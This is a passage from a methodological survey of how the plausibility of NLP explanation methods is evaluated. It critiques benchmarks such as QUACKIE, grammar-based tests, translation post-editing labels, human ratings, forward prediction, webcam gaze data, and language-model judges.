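| Gradient saliency | 91.1% | 74.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 91.3% | 61.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 85.9% | 66.7% |
| LIME, 100 samples | 69.9% | 58.0% |
| LIME, 10 samples | 38.5% | 37.7% |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 65.9% | 54.9% |
| SHAP, 10 samples | 32.9% | 30.5% |
| Random sentence | 25.4% | 24.6% |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that practitioners should use methods with access to the model's internals where they can. The figures for LIME and SHAP are poor evidence for this, because both methods were still improving steeply when the researchers reached their computing limit. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, which the researchers estimated would take close to 200 days for the whole benchmark. With 100 samples, it took about ten hours for one model on SQuAD. With 10, LIME has to estimate the importance of every word in a five-sentence paragraph from ten altered copies, so a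 result near chance isn't surprising.

Adding word scores or taking the highest one also gives different results. Switching from the sum to the highest score lowers gradient saliency from 91.1% to 80.8% on the question-answering model and raises integrated gradients from 85.9% to 87.1%, reversing their ranking. An evaluator should report both versions or choose one before seeing any results. For their random baseline, Rychener and colleagues gave random scores to sentences, but a method that scores words can favour long sentences, which are also more likely to contain the answer. Random word scores, combined in the same way as the real ones, would be a fairer baseline.

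The same method can do much better on one model than on the other, probably partly because the question-answering model computes its "yes" from scores for where the answer starts and ends, so its gradients lead to the answer. The classifier does not compute these scores. Its average probability for "yes" was also 1.00 to two decimal places on the four additional test sets, so saturation may have distorted its gradients. The hit rate doesn't show whether the classifier relied less on the answer sentence or the explanations were worse.

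Two further scores accompany the hit rate. One is the reciprocal of the target's rank, so a target in second place earns 0.5. On the question-answering model, gradient saliency averages 0.93 and random scores average 0.41. The other is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{(s_{\text{target}} - \text{mean of the other scores})^2}{\text{variance of the other scores}}$$

Here *s* is the score of a sentence. Rychener and colleagues treat this as a secondary measure. Evaluators would do better to leave it out, because the square lets a method that scores the target far below the other sentences do as well as one that scores it far above them. Gradient saliency gets 39.9, barely above the 37.3 for random scores. LIME with 10 samples gets 91.5 when a sentence's score is its highest word score, although it finds the target only 35.4% of the time. LIME sets many scores to exactly zero, which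 makes the variance small.

### Does the model need the answer sentence?

Rychener and colleagues checked their targets by deleting the answer sentence, which lowered the question-answering model's probability for "yes" by 0.70 on average. Keeping only the answer sentence lowered it by just 0.04. They conclude that the answer sentence is both necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

"Sufficient" is well supported, but "necessary" is doubtful, at least for the yes-or-no classifier. Deleting the answer sentence lowered its probability of "yes" by 0.62 on average. Rychener and colleagues note that this probability changes by either 0 or 1, so the classifier still output "yes" for about 38% of the paragraphs. Perhaps some paragraphs state the answer twice, or the classifier responds to any paragraph on the right topic. In those cases, an explanation that highlights another sentence may be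 accurate and still count as a miss. An evaluator can exclude these paragraphs, but doing so may favour explanation methods that work by deletion and, with a classifier like this one, removes over a third of the test set.

Rychener and colleagues also base the choice of a single sentence on a figure from the original SQuAD paper, where one sentence was enough to find the answer in 86.4% of cases. A method can score higher than this, as gradient saliency does, because the sentence with the answer may still be the more important one when a question needs two. But in those cases the target is incomplete. If a paragraph names a scientist in one sentence and continues "She was born there in 1867", a reader would want both sentences highlighted, but the test gives full credit for the second alone.

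The figure also comes from Wikipedia text and may be too high for informal writing. When Rychener and colleagues repeated their check on questions about Reddit posts, keeping only the answer sentence lowered the classifier's probability by 0.18, compared with 0.03 on SQuAD, so the classifier needed other sentences more often. The question-answering model showed no such difference, but it answered only 56% of the Reddit questions correctly, and those left in the test may have been the easier ones.

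Rychener and colleagues present *QUACKIE* as a test of faithfulness, meant to avoid a bias towards human intuition. It may be better suited to measuring plausibility, because someone who has to say why a text answers a question will almost certainly point to the sentence with the answer, even when the model relied on something else. The target also comes from human work, since people marked the answers when SQuAD was built. But the test is a coarse measure of plausibility, because a heat map gets full credit even if it highlights only "the" and "of" in the right sentence.

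The two models are small by current standards, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The same test can be built from any question-answering dataset that marks where the answer appears and in which one sentence is usually enough to answer the question. As with hybrid documents, the evaluator can ask a large language model to quote the sentence that supports its answer. For a system that retrieves several passages before it answers, the test can use the passage known to contain the answer instead of the sentence. Recent texts are better than SQuAD, which has been public for years and may well be in the training data.

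### The subject of a verb

A verb's form often depends on a word several places earlier. In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because of "children", although "telescope" is closer. Poerner and colleagues used this dependence in their second test. The model reads the part of a sentence before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. Parsing software finds the subject, so nobody has to mark it by hand, and the sentences come unaltered from Wikipedia.

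The test has two scores. When the prediction is correct, a method gets a hit on the first score if its highest-scored word is the subject. It gets a hit on the second if that word is any noun with the predicted number (singular or plural), whether or not the prediction is correct. For example, if the model correctly predicts a singular verb, "encourages", after "the link provided by the editor above", a method gets both hits for choosing "link" but only the second for choosing "editor".

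The second score can be used to examine errors. If the model wrongly predicts a plural after a singular subject, a plural noun elsewhere in the sentence probably caused the error, and a good explanation should point to that noun. The tests described so far exclude errors or, like the hybrid document test, use texts with no correct label.

On about 1.4 million correctly predicted sentences, LRP and DeepLIFT found the subject in 85–91% of cases, depending on the network. LIMSSE, the best method on hybrid documents, found it in only 62–67%. Poerner and colleagues expected this, because LIMSSE examines at most six words at a time and cannot detect connections over longer distances. It highlighted singular nouns wherever they appeared in the sentence. A ranking from one kind of task therefore may not hold for another.

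A randomly chosen word was the subject 27% of the time, but the word directly before the verb was the subject in about two thirds of the sentences. LIMSSE did no better than always choosing the word before the verb. An evaluator can make the test harder by keeping only sentences where a noun that differs from the subject in grammatical number comes between the subject and the verb. On the roughly 20,000 sentences that the networks got wrong, LRP pointed to a noun with the predicted number in 52–63% of cases. Some of these sentences may contain no such noun, so the highest possible score is unknown.

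### Cues that the target leaves out

Poerner and colleagues give a counterexample to their own test. In "few if any events in history are", the subject is "events", but "few" also shows that the verb will be plural. A method that scores "few" highest gets neither kind of hit, because "few" isn't a noun, but a reader would accept "few" as a reason. "Many", "these" and "several" raise the same problem. An evaluator could add such words to the target or drop the sentences that contain them, but both remedies work only for cues the evaluator has thought of.

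A test can also be too lenient if it only checks whether the right word is present. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) uses templates in which an early word determines a later one. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, a sentence about a bad dream follows, and the text ends just before the name of the capital. The target for the rationale is "Japan", and the sentence about the dream is a distractor. Each explanation method added words to a rationale, in its own order of importance, until the language model GPT-2 predicted "Tokyo" from those words alone.

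Every method included the target in at least 99% of its rationales, so this score doesn't distinguish them. They differed more in how often they left out the distractor. The paper's own method, which at each step adds the word that most raises the probability of "Tokyo", left it out of 43% of its rationales, while no other method did so in more than 13%. The average rationale had 7 words with the paper's method and between 14 and 38 with the others. The paper's method aims for short rationales, so it has an advantage on this measure. In general, tests should check for words that shouldn't be in the explanation as well as for the one that should.

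Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, object to preset targets more generally. A grammar test looks at one word of the output, which the evaluator has chosen because its explanation is known in advance. It can't show which other words in a generated text need explaining, and it overlooks uses of context that nobody expected. Their alternative, PECoRe, has two steps:

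1. Find the words in the output that depend on context. The model translates a sentence with the preceding sentences available. The evaluator then runs the same translation through the model without those sentences and compares the model's probabilities for each word. Words for which the probabilities change most count as context-sensitive.
2. Find the cues. For each context-sensitive word, a feature attribution scores the words of the preceding sentences, and the highest-scored ones count as its cues.

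In one example, a model translating a question into French writes "elles" (the feminine "they") when given the preceding sentences and "ils" (the masculine) without them. The first step identifies "elles", and the second looks for the words that made it feminine. The output is a list that pairs each word found in the first step with the words found for it in the second.

Applied to translations of Wikipedia text, this procedure found an error that no grammar test would have covered. A model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and the cue was "10:00", a time of day in the preceding sentence. In another translation, the model used "elles" for a king and a princess because of the phrase "mob of market women". Both explanations would probably convince a reader as accounts of why the model made a mistake.

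The experiments also showed how often a model gets the right word without the cue. In the best model's translations of 250 examples with ambiguous pronouns, 83% had the correct pronoun, but only 58% had it solely because of the context. The other 25% had the correct pronoun even without the preceding sentences. Sarti and colleagues attribute this to defaults, such as choosing the masculine. On examples that require choosing between two meanings of a word, the figures were 38% and 10%, so nearly three quarters of the correct translations didn't need the cue. With a preset target, the cue would count as the reason for these translations too. Running the model once without the cue identifies these cases, so the evaluator can leave them out.

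PECoRe still needs human annotations to measure plausibility, however. Sarti and colleagues calculated plausibility scores by comparing the listed pairs with cues that people had annotated in 650 translations. Scores on the pronoun examples fell noticeably when the procedure had to find the context-sensitive words itself instead of receiving them from the annotations. They take this to suggest that the usual evaluation, which starts from the right word, overestimates plausibility. But some of the supposed mistakes were words that did depend on context, which annotators had skipped because they were marking only pronouns or ambiguous words. Without annotations, PECoRe is best used to choose what a person should look at.

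### Words that translators corrected

Machine translation also has reusable labels. Quality estimation models predict how good a translation is without comparing it to a correct version. Many give each sentence a single score, and the natural explanation of a low score is the list of wrong words. Professional translators often correct machine translations, which is called post-editing, and software can align the two versions to find the words that changed.

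In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) trained models on sentence scores alone, then checked whether the words in the translation that feature attributions scored highest were ones the translator had changed. The table gives the share of sentences in which the translator had changed the top-scored word, counting only translations into English with at least one change.

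| Method | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72% | 61% | 90% |
| Attention weights | 67% | 45% | 87% |
| LIME | 29% | 54% | 72% |
| Random word | 27% | 34% | 63% |
| Model trained on word labels | 76% | 79% | 96% |

The figures for Nepali are high partly because the translations were so poor that translators had changed about 65% of the words. On Romanian, integrated gradients did nearly as well as a model trained specifically to find changed words, while LIME was barely better than chance. The researchers had expected LIME to do badly, because whether a word is a mistranslation depends on the surrounding words and the source sentence. They therefore applied the other methods to inner layers of the network, where each word's representation also reflects its context.

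They picked the best layer for each method on separate sentences that had word labels. This is legitimate if the aim is to find errors, but it means the labels helped choose the explanation they scored. Anyone evaluating an explanation that users will see should fix the layer first.

The paper's main results cover only translations that raters had scored below 70 out of 100, and the random baseline for Estonian looks wrong. Random scores picked out a changed word in 65% of the Estonian sentences, although translators had changed only 36% of the words. As with hybrid documents, calculating the chance rate from the labels is safer than relying on a single random run.

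The larger problem is that translators also change words that aren't wrong. One system rendered a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The original says that Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians on that date. The translator moved the date to the front, among other changes, and the alignment marked every word as an error. Three other people highlighted the words that explained their rating of the translation, and a majority chose only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

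Those highlights come from a competition that Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*. The competition set the same task, but the organizers commissioned new annotations instead of reusing error labels. Annotators rated 4,590 translations in four language pairs and highlighted the words that explained any rating below perfect. These highlights are gold rationales, so they can be used to check the post-editing labels.

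Post-editing labels mark many words that annotators don't highlight. For Romanian, the labels cover 22% of the translated words and the highlights cover 13%. Even if every highlighted word also had an error label, about two fifths of the labelled words would lie outside the highlights. For Estonian, the shares are 26% and 18%, so at least three tenths of the labelled words lie outside. An explanation that matched the annotators' highlights perfectly would therefore lose a good deal of recall when scored against the post-editing labels.

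A different scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), has experts mark each error and its type. This avoids counting harmless changes, but it is slow and the experts often disagree. Fomicheva and colleagues cite kappa values of 0.25–0.34 for MQM, compared with 0.45–0.67 for highlights on the translated text in their own data. Their annotation cost about €4,000, which is less than one euro per sentence, and most sentences had three or four annotators. At that price, an evaluator with access to bilingual annotators may do better to collect rationales than to reuse weaker labels.

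The competition also shows that a system can match error labels without explaining a score. The overall winner was trained to find errors using artificially labelled words. On German–Chinese translations, it was clearly the best at ranking the words labelled as errors above the others, but its sentence scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.29. Another team's sentence scores correlated at 0.50, but its word scores were much worse. If the part of a system that highlights errors is trained separately, its highlights may be plausible but have little to do with the score. To compare explanation methods, evaluators should run them all on the same sentence-level model, trained without word labels.

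When a translation leaves out a word, it contains nothing to highlight, so the annotators marked the untranslated source word instead. This fails when a system translating from Russian into German omits an article, because Russian has no articles and the source therefore has no word to mark. Error labels also can't be used to check explanations of why a model gave a perfect translation a high score, because the translation has no errors. When Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras looked at such cases, the most important words for the model tended to be common ones, which are presumably easy to translate.

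Explainable quality estimation has since become one of the four main kinds of competition in the field, according to the survey *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024). The same idea could be applied to models that flag faulty code, by checking whether their explanations point to the lines a programmer changed to fix the bug. These lines would have the same weakness as post-editing labels, because a fix often changes lines that were correct.

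Another test uses word alignments, which link each translated word to its counterpart in the source. Vafa and colleagues used 500 hand-aligned German–English sentence pairs to check explanations of individual translated words. The top-scored source word matched the alignment in 66% of cases for averaged attention weights, 64% for their own method and 63% for the size of the gradient. These differences are too small to justify choosing one method over another. Alignments also leave out relevant context beyond the counterpart. For example, an alignment links "elles" to "they", but the reason for the feminine form may be in an earlier sentence.

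### Choosing a label to reuse

Before using any of these targets, the evaluator should remove it from a sample of inputs and see whether the output changes. For translation errors, replacing the marked words with the translator's corrections is better than deleting them, and the predicted quality should rise. If the output often stays the same, the label doesn't mark what the model uses. A reader may still point to the target, but explanations that miss it will be hard to interpret. The table lists the labels and the assumption each depends on, including the document labels used for hybrid documents.

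| Label available | Target derived | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or rating of a whole document | Sentences from documents with the predicted label | Each sentence supports its document's label | Neutral or contrary sentences count as evidence |
| Position of the answer to a question | Sentence that contains the answer | The model needs this sentence and no other | The model still says "yes" without the sentence |
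| Grammatical analysis of a sentence | Subject of the verb | Only the subject shows whether the verb is plural | Other valid cues, such as "few", count as misses |
| Key word placed in a template | The key word | The model can't complete the text without it | Long explanations contain it along with irrelevant words |
| Alignment between source and translation | Counterpart in the source | A translated word depends only on its counterpart | The deciding cue is in another sentence |
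| Post-edited translation | Words that the translator changed | Every changed word was an error | Reordering marks correct words as errors |
| Translation errors marked by experts | The marked words | A low score is due to these errors | Experts disagree, and omitted words can't be marked |

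## Human ratings, predictions, gaze and votes in place of rationales

Reusing labels works only where somebody has already marked something useful in the input. People can also give evidence about plausibility without marking passages, by rating explanations, using them to guess the model's prediction, reading the input while a camera tracks their eyes, or voting on explanations in public.

### Rating explanations

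Ratings come closest to the definition of plausibility. A rater sees the input, the model's output and the explanation, and says how convincing the explanation is. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of the free-text explanations that language models gave with their answers after seeing at most 48 worked examples. The four tasks were deciding how two sentences are related (e-SNLI), answering commonsense questions, picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, and deciding whether a social media post is offensive.

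On three of the tasks, raters first had to choose the correct answer. They then answered "Does the explanation justify the answer?" for the model's explanation and for one written by a person. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. For each model and task, three people rated each of 360 examples. Each rater earned $1 for every ten examples, for a total of $108 before the crowdsourcing platform's fees.

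On a scale from 0 to 100, explanations written by people received an average rating of 76.3, compared with 50.6 for those from GPT-3 and 43.4 for those from UnifiedQA-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. Both models are long out of date, so the gap between them and people is weak evidence about current models. The details still show how an average rating can mislead.

For posts that weren't offensive, the models had learned to write the fixed sentence "This post does not imply anything offensive", which raters scored well over 90 out of 100. On offensive posts, where the model had to say what was wrong, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and UnifiedQA-3B 33.8. Counting only the offensive posts for this task lowers the overall averages to 45.6 for GPT-3, 35.8 for UnifiedQA-3B and 72.6 for people. Marasović and colleagues recommend breaking results down by label for this reason.

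The breakdown also shows that some labels are hard even for people to explain. Human explanations of why one sentence follows from another scored 63.5, compared with 82.5 for contradictions. When the second sentence repeats part of the first, there is little to explain. A model's score is therefore easier to interpret next to the human score for the same label than as a share of 100. Marasović and colleagues showed raters the human explanation as a reference point, but a rater who has just read one good reason may mark down a different one that is equally good.

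Raters saw only examples that the model had answered correctly. On the nonsense task, GPT-3's explanations scored 42.2 and UnifiedQA-3B's scored 33.4, but GPT-3 answered 74% of the examples correctly and UnifiedQA-3B 89%. Counting every wrong answer as zero would lower the scores to about 31 and 30. That would be too harsh, since a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, but a score that excludes wrong answers should be reported with the model's accuracy.

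Agreement between raters, which Marasović and colleagues measured with Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), varied by task. It was above 0.4 for every model on three tasks, but on the commonsense questions it was 0.32–0.38 for the UnifiedQA models and only 0.12 for GPT-3. These were also the questions that raters did not first answer themselves, because the researchers couldn't teach crowd workers to pick the best of several likely answers. A rater who prefers another answer may reject any explanation of the given one.

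GPT-3 led UnifiedQA-3B by 11 points on this task, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each model. Random disagreement largely cancels out over 360 examples, so the lead may be real. But the standard error accounts only for the choice of examples, and raters with different standards could produce a different average. Fleiss' kappa treats "yes" and "weak yes" as a full disagreement, so a version that gives partial credit for neighbouring answers suits a four-point scale better.

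Ratings also depend on who the raters are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis, where an explanation's technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Raters should therefore resemble the people who will read the explanations. Explanations can also affect how raters see the answer itself. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models sway people's judgement of how plausible an answer is. This doesn't invalidate a plausibility score, since plausible explanations persuade people, but it means that a high score is no evidence that the answer is right.

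Easy questions also no longer separate current models. In a small study for *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), three graduate students judged 80 explanations from two versions of Llama, before and after extra training. They accepted 98.8% of the original models' explanations as natural language and all of the retrained models' explanations. The paper reasonably presents this as a sanity check. To rank explanation methods, an evaluator needs to ask a harder question, or show raters two explanations of the same output and ask which is more convincing.

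### Guessing the model's output

In forward prediction, people see the input and the explanation and guess what the model predicted. Each guess is right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on how strictly someone uses a rating scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people understand a prediction or achieve a goal. Forward prediction is closer to a measure of utility than of plausibility, because an awkward explanation can still reveal the model's output.

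Chan and colleagues' user study collected both guesses and ratings, using tasks they credit partly to Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In each sentence, every method highlighted as many words as people had marked, so none could gain by highlighting more. In the table, DLM-FP and AA-FP are versions of UNIREX, and SGT+P and A2R+P are earlier methods with added training on gold rationales.

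| Highlighted words | Correct guesses | Confidence in the guess (1–4) | Fit with the prediction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3.02 | – |
| Gold rationale | 81% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| DLM-FP | 84% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| SGT+P | 81% | 2.34 | 3.64 |
| AA-FP | 72% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

Even with gold rationales, people's accuracy was not close to 100%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between correct and predicted labels, but that can't be the reason. In the first two rows, a guess counted as right if it matched the dataset's label, so model errors could not affect the score. People guessed that label more often when they saw no highlights. Perhaps the highlights drew attention to single words at the expense of the sentence.

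The 92% points to a more serious problem. The sentences were easy to classify and fully visible, so people could ignore the highlights and answer with the sentiment they read. Someone who does this agrees with the model whenever both are right or both are wrong. DLM-FP's classifier was about 94% accurate on this dataset. If its mistakes and people's are independent, ignoring the highlights would give:

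$$0.92 \times 0.94 + 0.08 \times 0.06 \approx 0.87$$

The best method's 84% is no better than this. The methods also came with different classifiers, and a classifier's predictions are harder to guess when it makes more mistakes. Good highlights would help people spot those mistakes, so A2R+P's 41% counts against it, but the figure depends on both the quality of the highlights and the classifier's error rate.

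An evaluator can fix most of these problems in the study design. All explanation methods should explain the same classifier, and one group of people should guess its predictions without any explanation. If the classifier got half of the chosen examples wrong, someone who only reads the input will guess its prediction correctly about half the time, and any accuracy above that has to come from the explanation.

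The four methods ranked in the same order by guesses and by ratings, but not by confidence. Of the four, A2R+P misled people most, yet they were most confident in their guesses with it. Kappa was 0.25 for guesses, 0.16 for ratings of fit and 0.13 for confidence, so guesses were somewhat more consistent than ratings.

Another design shows annotators only the rationale. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) gave them words extracted from 100 film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The answers matched the dataset's label 99% of the time with human rationales, 92% with the best continuous passages from the paper's own method, and 84% with random passages of the same length, about 30% of a review. Random passages did this well because reviewers tend to repeat their verdict.

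Scattered words scored 87% when the method chose them and 65% when they were chosen at random. When corrected for chance against random text of the same form, the method's score is 0.63 with scattered words and 0.50 with passages, although its raw score is higher with passages. People found scattered words harder to read, however, and may well prefer passages.

The test is affordable. Jain and colleagues paid $0.24 for a task that took about two minutes. At that rate, testing 100 texts with three annotators per text would cost about $72 per method, assuming one text per task. The test measures whether the rationale is enough to recover the correct label, and its scores should not be used in place of guesses about a particular model.

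*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition helps, so participants who predict the AI's decisions better than chance must have learned something about its decision rule. The paper treats this as a minimal requirement and cautions that it may not carry over to how well people and AI perform together. Such a task works well for comparing explanation methods but gives little evidence of whether doctors or moderators would accept the explanations in their own work.

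### Letting a language model do the guessing

Free-text explanations often contain the answer, which makes forward prediction trivial. "The reviewer loved the acting" leaves little doubt that the model predicted "positive". A common solution is to ask about a different input. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the explanation, and has to say how the model will answer a follow-up question. The score is the improvement over the same test without the explanation:

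$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this test to compare feature attributions put into words with explanations that models wrote themselves. They explained the answers of three models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, to 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. A language model, GPT-5-mini, made all the predictions, with no human participants. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of follow-up answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, averaged over the three models.

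| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word, in a fixed template | 8.6 |
| Explanation that the model wrote after answering | 3.5 |
| Attribution result that a language model rewrote fluently | 2.1 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 |

The fluent rewriting helped far less than the stiff template with the full sentence. Hong and Roth didn't ask anyone to rate the explanations, but readers may well prefer the fluent version. If so, ratings and predictions would rank the explanations differently, and an evaluator would have to decide which measure matters for the intended use.

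Llama's written reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that helps to predict any model reading the same passage. In one case, a follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning had pointed out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini then changed its guess from "1890" to "no answer", which was correct. The explanation had helped it to read the passage, but may have given it no information about the model that wrote it. Giving the predictor another model's explanation, as Hong and Roth did, is an easy way to measure this effect.

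The result also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, written reasoning still came first, and the template with the full sentence was still the best of the attributions. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the target models, with and without explanations in the training data. The benefit of explanations for these small models agreed with GPT-5-mini's gains for written reasoning, but agreed little or not at all for the attributions in templates.

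Hong and Roth leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those of people. In their earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), they had people and language models take the same kind of test on a subset of explanations from GPT-4. A study that uses a model as the predictor should also test people on a subset, because otherwise the score shows only how useful an explanation is to that model.

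### Following readers' eyes

In eye-tracking, people only have to do the task. They read the input to answer a question while software records how long they look at each word. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested whether recordings from ordinary webcams could replace annotated rationales. They describe laboratory recordings as at least as expensive as rationales and webcam recordings as much cheaper, but give no prices. The recordings can be reused, as gold rationales can.

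The data came from 126 people reading in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. Each saw a question, then read a paragraph containing the answer while the question stayed visible. Brandl and colleagues divided the time each reader spent on a word by that reader's total time on the paragraph, then averaged the results over readers. For comparison, they used the answers marked in a question-answering dataset as rationales, which averaged two or three words. With rationales this short, a reader who looks at "capital of France is" in the "Paris" example would lose credit for looking at relevant context.

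Reading time agreed modestly with the location of the answer. Brandl and colleagues measured agreement by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a word from the answer received more reading time than another word from the paragraph. The mean was about 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German, where chance is 0.5. LRP, applied to four language models, scored between 0.67 and 0.96 on the same answers, higher than reading time in most cases.

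Gaze was more useful for ranking explanation methods. For each of 12 combinations of model and language, Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by their agreement with gaze and then by their agreement with the marked answers. The two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 can't be significant with only five methods, so the calculation presumably combined repeated rankings, and its significance is little evidence that the result would hold for other methods. Attention weights from a network's first layer consistently ranked higher against gaze than against the answers, so an evaluator who relied on gaze would tend to favour them.

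People can look at a word for a long time without treating it as a reason. In all three languages, people who spent longer on a text were more likely to answer wrongly, so long reading times can indicate confusion. Agreement with the marked answer was also lower when the answer came late in the paragraph, probably because people read everything before it and stop once they find it. Comparisons between texts with answers in different positions therefore partly reflect how much people had to read.

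The recordings vary in quality. On a small set of English texts, the software's average accuracy in locating a reader's gaze was 24% for paid crowd workers and at least 40% for two groups of unpaid volunteers, one at home and one in a controlled room. Even in that room, where everyone had the same laptop and lighting, accuracy ranged from 11% to 70%. It averaged 54% for people without glasses and 20% for people with them. Excluding poor recordings is sensible but may remove most people who wear glasses, who are older on average.

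Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze data can't yet fully replace good rationales but is useful where nobody can collect them. That seems right if the goal is a rough ranking of methods. Like gold rationales, gaze has a mismatch between correct and predicted labels, because people read without seeing the model's output.

### Votes and games

Ratings and guesses are collected in artificial settings, from people who are paid for their attention. The position paper *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) proposed collecting reactions in more natural settings, but it includes no experiments, so its suggestions are untested.

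Schlegel and colleagues propose testing explanation methods on social media. A system would find misleading posts and reply to each with a generated explanation of why it is misleading. Researchers would then compare methods by how often people share the replies, or by how much the replies slow the spread of the original claim. People would react for their own reasons, and the only cost would be running the system. Schlegel and colleagues want to measure usefulness, which they distinguish from plausibility, because someone may accept an explanation of why a claim is false and share the claim anyway.

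Votes and shares also depend on more than the explanation. Early replies get more attention, jokes do better than careful arguments, and people tend to approve of verdicts that suit their politics. Some people share a reply to mock it. To attribute a difference to the explanations, researchers would have to assign methods to posts at random. They would also have to leave some posts without a reply to estimate how far a claim would have spread anyway.

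Schlegel and colleagues point out a conflict between getting impartial judgments and avoiding harm. If a reply states that a machine wrote it, people may judge the label instead of the explanation. If it doesn't, they may believe and pass on an incorrect explanation without knowing that a machine wrote it. False accusations are a particular danger, because the system will sometimes call a true post misleading in front of its author's followers. Disclosure is safer, and it has little effect on comparisons between methods because every reply carries the same notice. A mock news feed with consenting participants would avoid most of the harm but would be less realistic.

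The other proposal is a game based on "Beat the AI" benchmarks, in which players write inputs that fool a classifier but not other people. In the version for explanations, an input enters the benchmark only if most annotators vote that the system's explanation of it is poor. According to the paper, a game motivates annotators, at least for a while. Each round still needs people to write inputs and several more to vote on the explanations.

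Such a collection helps developers see where explanations fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail in ordinary use, because players search for unusual inputs. The benchmark is also biased against the system that the players attacked. Another system may look better on the collected inputs only because nobody was trying to break it, so a fair comparison needs players to attack each system equally. Voters who know that a poor explanation earns someone points may be too quick to reject explanations, so they should also judge some from outside the game without knowing which are which. In a game about hate speech, players would also have to write abusive posts and voters would have to read them.

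## Language models as judges of plausibility

Ratings, guesses and votes require people to look at every new batch of explanations. A language model can take over part of this work by checking whether an explanation supports the answer it comes with, writing the reference rationale that annotators would otherwise supply, or rating explanations as a person would. Most recent tests concern ratings, but the other two uses are narrower and easier to inspect.

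### Checking whether the explanation supports the answer

Textual entailment models, trained on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, output the probabilities that one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) used such models to compute a "pseudo-plausibility" score for free-text explanations. They wanted to train small models to explain their answers but had only a few worked examples. To get more, they had a model answer unlabelled questions with explanations, scored each pair of explanation and answer for entailment, and added the highest-scoring pairs to the training data.

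In its simplest form, the explanation is the first text and the answer, written as a full statement, is the second:

$$\text{pseudo-plausibility} = P(\text{the answer follows from the explanation})$$

For the question "Where should you keep milk?" and the answer "in the refrigerator", the explanation "Milk spoils unless it stays cold, and a refrigerator keeps food cold" should score high, while "Milk comes from cows" should score low. The evaluator can also score highlighted words. In the film review from the first section, it would test whether "The reviewer liked the film" follows from "truly wonderful surprise".

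Chen and colleagues checked the score with human raters and report that it can identify pairs with a plausible explanation and a correct answer. This supports using the score as a filter, which works as long as most of the pairs it keeps are good. Ranking explanation methods is harder because the score also has to be accurate for mediocre and poor explanations.

Entailment also differs from plausibility in predictable ways. "Milk belongs in the refrigerator" entails the answer but explains nothing. "Milk must stay hot, so you should keep it in the oven" entails a wrong answer, and no reader would accept it. Before scoring, an evaluator can delete sentences that merely state the answer, which deals with the first problem. The second remains because entailment models assume the explanation is true.

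### Metrics trained to score text

Other models produce a quality score directly. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them to study quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. BARTScore uses a language model to measure how well an explanation matches a human-written reference, so it can't be used without one. TIGERScore, a version of Llama 2 trained to find errors in a text, needs no reference. It subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each error it finds, so an explanation with no detected errors scores 0.

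The researchers also had people rate explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5, each in its original form and compressed in three ways. This gives 12 sets of explanations with both human ratings and metric scores. The explanations from one compressed 32-billion-parameter model had the lowest human ratings, 2.55 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 2.47 for coherence, and also the lowest BARTScore. Their TIGERScore was −0.27, better than the −0.44 for the uncompressed model's explanations, which people had rated 3.41 on both qualities. The set that people trusted most had the worst TIGERScore, −0.90.

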